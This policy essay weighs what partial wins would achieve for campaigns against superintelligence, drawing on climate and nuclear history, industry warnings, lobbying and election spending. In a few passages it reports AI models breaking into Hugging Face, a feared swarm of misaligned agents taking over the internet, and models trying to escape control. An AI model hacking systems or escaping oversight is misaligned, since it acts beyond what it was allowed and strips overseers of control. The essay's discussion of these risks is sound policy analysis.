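Movements seldom win a maximal demand in full, so it matters what a partial win would achieve. Congress might pass the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill without the ban, or the United States might stop training large models while China carried on. People who fear superintelligence disagree about whether either outcome would make anyone safer. Climate campaigners can calculate what a partial win would achieve, and nuclear campaigners can point to some risks that fell.

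### Tonnes and warheads

The planet warms roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. The IPCC, the UN's climate science body, estimated in its 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* that every 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45 °C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which at the central estimate comes to 1.1 °C, close to the warming that thermometers show.

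Suppose a campaign demands an end to coal and wins only a schedule of plant closures that avoids 40 Gt of CO2. At 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 Gt, that would prevent 0.018 °C of warming, with a likely range of 0.011 to 0.025 °C. The 40 Gt is a little less than one year's emissions. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, puts the 2026 total at 43.3 Gt. Nobody would feel the difference in temperature, but avoiding another 40 Gt would prevent the same amount of warming again. Climate campaigners can therefore accept a tenth of what they demand and then campaign for more.

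A climate campaign that achieved only half its goal would slow global warming but not stop it, because temperatures stabilize only when net emissions reach zero. Halving today's emissions would cut carbon dioxide's contribution to warming from about 0.2 °C per decade to 0.1 °C. Harm does not rise as smoothly as temperature, though. The IPCC cannot rule out tipping points such as much faster melting in Antarctica, and it expects them to become more likely as the planet warms. Each fraction of a degree avoided is therefore more valuable, because it also lowers the chance of crossing a tipping point.

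Partial limits reduce nuclear risks less evenly. The 1963 test ban allowed underground testing, and France and China, which did not join, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. Fallout still dropped sharply, because the countries that stopped atmospheric testing had done most of it. Flying fewer bombs also lowers the chance that an accident sets one off. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded.

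The destruction in an all-out war falls much more slowly than the number of warheads. In the 1960s, Pentagon analysts estimated that 800 one-megaton warheads would kill about 96 million people in the Soviet Union and destroy 77 percent of its industry. Halving the attack to 400 warheads would reduce deaths by less than a quarter, to about 74 million, and still destroy 76 percent of industry. Two of the analysts, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, published the estimates in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*

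Arms control has also remained partly successful after a country abandoned a treaty. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, and as Scher and colleagues note, UN sanctions did not stop its program. Its neighbors became less safe, but the treaty was still worth having because nearly every other member kept its promise.

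### When one builder is enough

Many ban advocates think a ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would protect no one if even one developer broke it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expected every human being to die shortly afterward. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, Yudkowsky compares the outcome to rocks falling off cliffs. He holds that past some level of capability, safety tools and good intentions make no difference. Scher and colleagues are less certain of the outcome but agree that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

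A distinction drawn by the economist Scott Barrett helps explain what follows if they are right. In his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), he asked how countries' contributions to global public goods combine. These goods benefit every country, whether or not it helped to pay for them.

The climate benefit of cutting emissions depends on the total cut across all countries. Monaco and Montenegro could skip a climate agreement and hardly affect it, as a review of Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?* points out. For other goods, which Barrett calls weakest-link goods, the benefit to everyone depends on the smallest contribution. Eradicating a disease works this way, because a single country that still has the disease can reinfect the rest.

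A third kind of global public good needs only one capable supplier. Barrett's example in Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* is deflecting an asteroid, which one country could do alone and would have a strong incentive to do. Yudkowsky sees superintelligence as the opposite case, because one project could cause the disaster alone and preventing it therefore depends on whoever is least willing to hold back.

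The world has met a weakest-link demand in full at least once, by eradicating smallpox. The disease killed between 1.5 and 2 million people in 1967. In 1977, health workers in Somalia isolated the last patient with naturally spreading smallpox. About $100 million in international aid helped to save roughly $1.35 billion a year, yet Barrett shows that rich countries gave grudgingly and the effort nearly failed. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and he doubts that a campaign begun after that would have succeeded.

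Smallpox eradication had a great advantage in that once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one wanted to eliminate it too, because it could then stop vaccinating. Economists call this a coordination game, in which each country prefers to do its part as long as the others do theirs. If the last country would rather hold out, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and somebody has to enforce the agreement.

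Whether the last holdout would respect a ban on superintelligence depends on what it believes. A government convinced that building one would kill its own citizens has no reason to try, but a government that expects to become the dominant power has a strong reason, and its chances look better as more rivals drop out. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to support a halt once they understand the danger, but they do not rely on it. Their draft agreement would allow members to sabotage or, as a last resort, bomb the facilities of a state that went ahead.

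### Ten developers

Under a weakest-link rule, a ban on superintelligence fails if any one developer proceeds, so even high compliance may not be enough. As a toy model, suppose ten developers can build superintelligence, and each has a 0.95 probability of complying with a ban, independently of the others. The probability that all ten comply is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, which leaves a 40 percent chance that at least one proceeds. With five developers, that chance is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If one developer is certain to proceed, it is 100 percent, whatever the others do.

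| Developers | Chance that at least one proceeds |
|---|---|
| Five, each 95% likely to comply | 23% |
| Ten, each 95% likely to comply | 40% |
| Ten, each 99% likely to comply | 10% |
| Ten at 95%, all making the same choice | 5% |
| Ten at 95% every year, for ten years | 99% |
| Ten, one of them certain to proceed | 100% |

Even a partly successful ban on advanced AI reduces risk. Cutting the number of capable developers from ten to five removes almost half the risk, and better compliance removes more. Restraint becomes worthless only if someone is sure to go ahead anyway, and critics of a ban often assume that China will.

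In a weakest-link problem, the outcome depends most on the developer least likely to comply, which is obscured by giving every developer the same probability. If nine developers are each 99 percent likely to comply and a tenth is 50 percent likely, the chance that at least one proceeds is 54 percent. Making the nine certain to comply would lower that chance only to 50 percent, while raising the tenth's probability of complying to 60 percent would lower it to 45 percent. A campaign that persuades developers who are already cautious may therefore gain members without reducing the risk much.

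How independently developers decide matters even more. Five companies in one country, under the same law and inspectors, will tend to comply or cheat together. If all ten developers made the same choice, the risk would be 5 percent, while if no two ever defected in the same circumstances, it would be 50 percent. A treaty that two governments enforced on their own companies would replace ten decisions with two, and the risk would fall to about 10 percent. This is a good argument for starting with Washington and Beijing, provided that each can control what happens on its territory and check what the other is doing.

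The model also treats compliance as a single decision, but a permanent ban requires developers to comply every year. If ten developers each had a 5 percent chance of defecting in any given year, the ban would almost certainly fail within a decade. To keep the ten-year risk at 10 percent, each developer's annual chance of defecting would have to be about one in a thousand. A pause has to last for less time, an advantage that both sides tend to overlook.

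Finally, a project that proceeds might not cause a catastrophe, since it could fail or its superintelligence could turn out to be safe. If there is a 10 percent chance that the first superintelligence is catastrophic, the 40 percent in the example becomes a 4 percent chance of disaster. Safety research that halved the 10 percent would then help as much as a treaty that halved the 40 percent. If catastrophe is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky believes, safety research done during the race can do very little, and only stopping the builders helps.

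That is the main disagreement between Yudkowsky and people who would rather combine many partial measures. In an exchange posted as *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill objects that the book comes closer to relying on a single solution. He says he knows nobody who puts the chance of ruin at 10 percent and also thinks a global moratorium is the only workable way to reduce it. Scher and colleagues come close, arguing that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt and that no other solution is acceptable, because they doubt that anyone, including regulators, knows how to make advanced AI safe. Someone who thinks safety research is going reasonably well should value partial measures much more.

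### What delay buys

Even if one developer is certain to proceed, the timing still matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. These 2025 estimates cover the time others would need to reach the current frontier. Nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies, so the disaster Scher and colleagues fear could be more than six months away even if the halt achieved nothing.

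A delay helps only if people use the time well. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, though it might also be too short. Researchers would use the pause to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Governments could prepare for mass unemployment and misuse. Six months would be too short for much of this, but it could be enough to finish a set of safety tests or negotiate a longer halt.

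A halt by one country could also backfire. The leading developer can slow down for a while without losing first place. If it uses up its lead early, it may have none left when its models become dangerous and a few months of testing would be most useful. Some people who take the risk seriously oppose an early American halt for this reason. Climate policy has a milder version of this problem. Barrett notes that when some countries restrict emissions, polluting industries gain an advantage elsewhere, and the rise in emissions there cancels part of the benefit.

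A partly adopted treaty might delay advanced AI for less time than it seemed to. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. Suppose governments adopted the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ operations on training but dropped its restrictions on research. After a little over four years, a training run of about 10²² operations, small enough not to need approval under the draft, would match the capability that had once required 10²⁴. Developers could then use ever smaller groups of chips to train the systems the cap was meant to prevent, while still complying with it.

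Scher and colleagues also sketch a six-stage plan for their treaty. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems and notify each other of large training runs. They would not negotiate limits or test ways of checking them until the third stage. The treaty would take effect in the fourth, and the last two stages would be for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence carefully.

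They call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. It still answers the charge that they want all or nothing, because a hotline is useful even without a treaty. But the first two stages would not stop anyone from training a larger model. Early steps in climate policy reduce warming directly, whereas these stages would mostly make a later halt easier to agree on. If that halt never came, they would mainly be useful for preventing misunderstandings and cyberattacks.

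### A cliff or a slope

The argument over partial success would be easier to settle if people knew whether danger rises gradually with capability or jumps at some point. According to a review in Lawfare, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cannot conclusively settle what happens before the first superhuman system, which leaves this question open. A sudden jump would give developers no early failures to learn from, but if danger rises gradually, they could learn from such failures as aircraft engineers did, and each limit that slowed progress would give them more chances to do so.

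Most of the harms people expect from AI seem to be gradual. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, an essay from spring 2023, argues that spam, job losses and automated crime may grow with each increase in capability, just as each tenth of a degree of warming makes the climate somewhat worse. The essay makes one exception, for the point at which AI could escape human control, and adds that nobody knows where that point is. A cap on capability would therefore help limit fraud, but it is uncertain whether it would help prevent an AI takeover.

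The climate movement's target of limiting warming to 1.5 °C focused attention and gave campaigners a standard to hold governments to. But many people came to see it as the line between safety and ruin, while scientists had described many separate thresholds at different temperatures, some of which would take thousands of years to unfold. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by someone who has spent most of a working life on climate change, says the movement built "a cliff that wasn't there." When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5 °C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost, and they switched to saying that every fraction of a degree matters.

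The year 2024 was less of a turning point than it appeared. Human activity caused 1.36 °C of that year's warming, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024*, and El Niño and an unusually warm North Atlantic caused the rest. Governments judge the Paris limit by a long-term average, which is still below 1.5 °C but will soon exceed it. CSIRO puts the remaining carbon budget for an even chance of staying under 1.5 °C at 150 Gt, less than four years of current emissions. The budget for 2 °C is 1,035 Gt, or 24 years, so there will still be much to protect after the world misses the 1.5 °C target.

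The same writer sees a similar fixation in debates about when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and suspects that no single moment will turn the technology from safe to dangerous. If a campaign names a date or model size as the threshold and it passes without visible harm, opponents can say the warning was false, as they could after the 2023 pause letter, and supporters may decide it is too late to act.

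Yudkowsky avoids the first of these mistakes by refusing to attach dates to his warning. "What is this obsession with timelines?" he asked, according to The Decoder. He would presumably reply to the climate comparison that loss of control over AI is a point of sudden catastrophe and 1.5 °C was not. He may be right, but any number written into law would still be a guess about where that point lies. Campaigners would do better to defend a limit on training as a safety margin, as Scher and colleagues do, so that crossing it without disaster does not discredit the reason for having it.

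### Decades or years

The nuclear and climate movements had a long time to add one partial success to another. Eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the atmospheric test ban, and 57 between Keeling's first measurements and the Paris Agreement. In the climate case, time also made the demand cheaper to meet. Solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, according to *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, and once unthinkable policies became affordable. With AI, by contrast, progress in algorithms makes the systems that campaigners want to ban cheaper every year. According to the essay, safe systems are unlikely ever to become cheaper than unsafe ones the way solar power became cheaper than coal.

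The timetable for nuclear weapons looks long partly because of hindsight. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Four months later the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock to three minutes to midnight. Freeze campaigners believed they might have very little time, and they had decades only because no war came. Climate change does unfold slowly, so its contrast with AI is stronger.

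Forecasters disagree about how long AI campaigners have. Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033, but those forecasts date from 2025. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60 percent chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, which is near the early end of that range. In July, the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 for the first general AI system.

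The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is at the late end of the range. Its expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for general AI, assuming that it arrives this century, and a group of people with strong forecasting records gave 2047. The definition was demanding, since the system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that its median expert seems to be underestimating progress. None of these forecasts is about superintelligence, which could follow general AI within months or take much longer.

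The value of a partial success depends on when advanced AI arrives. If AI can build its successors by the end of 2028, the six-month delay from an American halt would be about a quarter of the time remaining, and if general AI arrives in 2050, about 2 percent. Short timelines make a brief delay more valuable, but they leave less time to progress from a hotline to a treaty. Countries took 33 years to get from the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests to a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has still not entered into force.

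## Warnings from the people who run the companies

People building advanced AI have made some of the shortest forecasts for when it will arrive, and several have warned that it could end in disaster. In October 2014 Elon Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat." The following February, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December both helped found OpenAI, which Altman now heads. Dario Amodei led research there before leaving with several colleagues to start Anthropic in 2021. In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent.

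In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ..." The statement did not commit them to any specific action. Two weeks earlier Altman had suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government create an agency to license the most capable models.

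### The statements of 2026

The warnings came faster in 2026. In January, Amodei published a 38-page essay on the "real danger" that superhuman AI would damage civilization unless people intervened quickly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June, Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" dangerous AI work, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

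On July 28, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned of a "real risk" that AI would soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The letter had 1,171 signatures within a day and later passed 1,200. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory.

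The signatories asked for a way to slow automated research but left open whether anyone should use it, which allowed people who disagree about a good deal to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

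Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

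Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out.

On September 23 Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). The same day, Sanders introduced his bill in the Senate, and several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer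 speaking only for himself, considered existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path and said that a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future," according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

On November 22 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was "arriving" and that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are. He was reacting to a claim that an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Other mathematicians had not yet confirmed the proof. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reported that Wang called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and said the whole industry would probably have to take "meaningfully different actions," which he did not specify.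 Musk announced that day that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," according to Mint's *Elon Musk says 'super intelligence has arrived'*. If he is right, the ban would apply to something the industry already has.

### Pacing and a ban

None of these executives has asked for a ban. Those calls have come from employees such as Scholz and from scientists who have left the industry, such as Hinton. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

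A treaty that bound China would address only the first of Amodei's three reasons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that covered every relevant party, and presumes that he would not. Campaigners need to know the answer because an executive who shares their fear is a potential ally if he would stop when everyone else did, but an opponent of the ban if he would carry on regardless.

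Talk of "pace" lets officials take the danger seriously without stopping anything. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, credits the July letter's success partly to how carefully it separated pacing from a pause, slowdown or shutdown. In most movements, the moderates who benefit from a radical flank are other campaigners, but here they include the companies the radicals want to stop. A senator nervous about voting for the Sanders-Casar bill can instead support embedded evaluators and cite the head of Anthropic.

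After the UN briefing, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the talk of pacing but demanded licenses, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of Wang's post but complained that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should intervene.

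The two sides have moved closer on recursive self-improvement. Amodei's November principles for legislation include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement," and Casar says his bill targets the same process. The remaining disagreement is about how much automated research to allow, a narrower question than whether to build advanced AI at all.

### What ExxonMobil knew

Climate campaigners built much of their case against oil companies on the difference between what company scientists found and what executives told the public. In January 2023, Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes published *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* in *Science*. They compared the warming that occurred with every known temperature projection that Exxon and ExxonMobil scientists had recorded in internal documents and journal articles between 1977 and 2003. Depending on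 the test, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate. The average projection was 0.20 ± 0.04 °C of warming per decade.

They also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and one no better than assuming the temperature will stay the same scores zero. The company's projections averaged 72 percent. The projections James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988, in the testimony that made global warming front-page news, scored between 38 and 66 percent.

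Meanwhile, the company's executives told the public that the science was shaky. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, said in a 1997 speech in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier, and in 1999 he dismissed climate projections as resting on unproven models or "sheer speculation." In a 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes found that 80 percent of the internal documents they examined acknowledged human-caused climate change, while 81 percent of the company's newspaper advertorials expressed doubt about it. ExxonMobil rejects the accusation that it knew about climate change and misled the public. Its scientists published many of their results in journals, so the findings were not all secret.

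The documents helped campaigners show that a company had misled people about its own product. This evidence prompted state investigations and lawsuits, and people could understand it without knowing anything about climate models. Campaigners against superintelligence cannot accuse Altman or Amodei of denying a danger that both men describe in public.

The contrast is weaker for other oil companies and in later years. In May 1997 John Browne, the chief executive of BP, said at Stanford that companies should act on climate change before the science was settled. BP promised to cut emissions from its own operations to 10 percent below their 1990 level, met the target years early, and kept expanding its production of oil and gas. ExxonMobil eventually accepted the science and endorsed a carbon tax. In 2021 Greenpeace activists secretly filmed one of its lobbyists, Keith McCoy, saying that the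 tax would never happen and that supporting it gave the company a talking point. ExxonMobil's chief executive said the remarks did not represent the company's position.

AI executives today are in roughly Browne's position. They admit the danger, propose a measure of their own and continue to expand. Opponents can still hold them to account, but they have to compare promises with conduct, which takes longer than publishing a memo. Mowshowitz has begun to do this, observing that the companies have given evaluators access, but not quite the employee-like access they promised.

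President Trump has been the loudest in denying the danger. On September 14, two days after Amodei's essay, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against the technology, NDTV's *SICK Conspiracy* reported. He likened it to what he calls the "Global Warming Scam," according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* noted that he also told a conference that "we have to be a little bit careful." Two weeks later, he hosted the companies at the White House to sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

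Campaigners can argue with Trump, but he has no laboratory or hidden projections for them to expose. Even a leaked company memo predicting catastrophe would be hard to use the way climate campaigners used Exxon's graphs, because anyone could check those graphs against two decades of thermometer readings. The nearest equivalent would be a test result a company had concealed, such as evidence that a model tried to escape. If evaluators get full access, they would be well placed to find one.

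### The scientists of 1945

Nuclear history offers a closer parallel, and several signatories of the July letter drew on it themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, compared AI that improves AI to a runaway chain reaction. On June 11, 1945, five weeks before the first nuclear test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory finished a report for the secretary of war. James Franck, a German-born Nobel laureate, chaired the group, and Szilard was a member. The scientists argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the chance of international control. They recommended first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island.

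Four senior physicists advising the government, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, reported on June 16 that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use of the bomb. Szilard then drafted a petition to President Truman. The final version of July 17, which 70 scientists in Chicago signed, asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the terms of surrender in detail and refused them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, opposed the petition, and it never reached Truman.

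The nuclear case also had warnings from insiders, since the Franck group and the petitioners had built the bomb they warned about. But the army owned it and could ignore them. Even the contractors had little money at stake. DuPont, which built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, took a profit of one dollar. Amodei and Altman run their companies and can order a training run to stop, although each says that his rivals would then pull ahead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the predicament as one in which no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

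Ordinary employees of AI companies are much more like the Chicago scientists, but they have more leverage because they can quit and join a competitor. They used some of that leverage this year. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned $25 million political donation after many of the company's employees objected.

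The scientists' record after the war is relevant to campaigners because these insiders won a regulator but could not persuade the government to forgo a weapon that a rival might build. They organized and lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 they got a civilian commission instead, though not international control. In October 1949 a government advisory committee under Oppenheimer recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet built. Truman ordered work on it to continue three months later, after the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb. In 1954 the government took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly over his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

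### Whether insiders persuade people

Ban campaigners often use the companies' warnings. After Wang's post, Representative Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to speak before Congress acted. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia said in his reelection victory speech that tech titans were building bunkers while warning that their own product risked human extinction.

Psychologists have long known that people are more persuasive when they seem to argue against their own interests, which is why warnings from AI executives might work. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had students read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for weaker courts, but he was about as convincing as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. In 2018, Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs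 found that corrections of misinformation about climate science changed Americans' views most when they came from a Republican politician, who seemed to be speaking against his party's interest.

Neither experiment used an AI executive as the speaker, and the effect depends on readers believing the speaker has something to lose. Readers will discount the warning "our product might end the world" if they think it is a boast about the product's power.

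Polls cannot isolate the effect either. Days after the 2023 extinction statement, the research group Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of US adults agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed, but it had no earlier poll for comparison. In September 2025 Gallup found that 80 percent of adults wanted rules for AI safety even if development slowed, according to Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*. Most of the warnings described here came later, so they can't be the main reason people want regulation.

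A majority of voters now seems to support a pause, whatever the cause. According to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, CNBC found in the fall of 2026 that 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, and 32 percent did not. By then voters had also lived through a series of cyberattacks and months of arguments over data centers.

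### Hype and capture

The first of two suspicions about the companies' motives is that their warnings are advertising. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, and Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" among the common readings of Amodei's September essay. Quartz read his January essay partly as a positioning statement.

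This theory fits poorly with the timing of Musk's and Altman's first warnings, which they gave before OpenAI existed, when neither had a model to sell. It also conflicts with Trump's complaint that AI companies were asking for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy." Still, a belief can be both sincere and good for business. Someone who is convinced that superintelligence is dangerous and that somebody will build it has a reason to found a company and build it first.

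The second suspicion is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep out competitors. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic illustration in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because legal sellers had to close. In 2023 Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to win regulation that would protect them from free, openly available models. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." After the September essay, China's *Global Times* complained of "regulatory monopolies" meant to preserve American dominance.

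The charge has some merit. Audits and licenses cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and Amodei promises that pacing would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." An agreement between competitors to slow down is also the kind of coordination that antitrust law exists to prevent, which is why OpenAI has lobbied for protection when companies share information.

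Amodei's policy positions count against the claim that his warnings are an attempt to capture regulation. A company that wanted to do so would normally ask Congress for one national law that overrides stricter state laws and limits its liability. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and opposes any weakening of liability.

A permanent ban on superintelligence would be an odd goal for a company seeking to profit from regulation, since it would forbid the leading companies' most ambitious product. The temporary pause in the Sanders-Casar bill is easier to exploit. Companies could keep selling models they had already released, but nobody could train a new competitor above the bill's threshold, so the firms ahead when the pause began would stay ahead until it ended.

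Some researchers, including LeCun, think the warnings are wrong. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it with ordinary tools such as audits, monitoring and security. It also argues that restricting who may build AI would do harm by concentrating power and making society less resilient. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, replied to Wang's post that no superintelligence is coming and that the danger comes from the people who control the technology.

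Critics of the 2023 pause letter, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, also argued that talk of hypothetical catastrophes distracts from harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this claim in three experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This answers the objection as far as public concern goes, but legislators have limited time, and a hearing on extinction could still displace one on hiring software.

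### Lobbying and election money

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). From July to September, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record quarter for each. The watchdog group POGO put the three companies' combined spending that quarter at about $7.5 million, compared with $5.8 million in their filings. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to accounting methods. Each company still reported less than Google, which regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

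The totals do not show what the companies wanted. Anthropic publicly supports tighter export controls on chips, one of the subjects it lobbied on, although Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Election spending shows the industry's split more clearly. Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums, opposed each other in the midterms.

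| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter rules, with states free to add their own |
| Best-known backers | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

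NDTV Profit's totals come partly from the groups themselves, and the outlet published them while two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. By the fall, Public First's political arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The Los Angeles Times reported in *'I got crushed'* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are independent of the networks, although OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive Leading the Future. Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to fight state regulation.

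Leading the Future's higher success rate is largely due to its choice of candidates, many of whom had safe seats. Its clearest victory was the defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and lost his primary by 39 percent to 35. But the candidate it spent the most on in the general election, a Republican running for Senate in South Carolina, lost despite more than $4 million in support. Many of the advertisements on both sides never mentioned AI, so the results are weak evidence of what voters think of it.

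An AI developer was the largest known donor to a campaign for stricter regulation of AI, and that campaign outspent its opponents. Oil companies have no record of funding campaigns to regulate their own industry on this scale. This is probably the strongest evidence that the two industries differ in more than rhetoric. It is of limited use to people who want a ban, though, because neither side campaigned for one. The industry's money went into a contest between lighter and stricter rules, either of which would let the companies continue developing AI.

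## Who benefits now and who would pay for a ban

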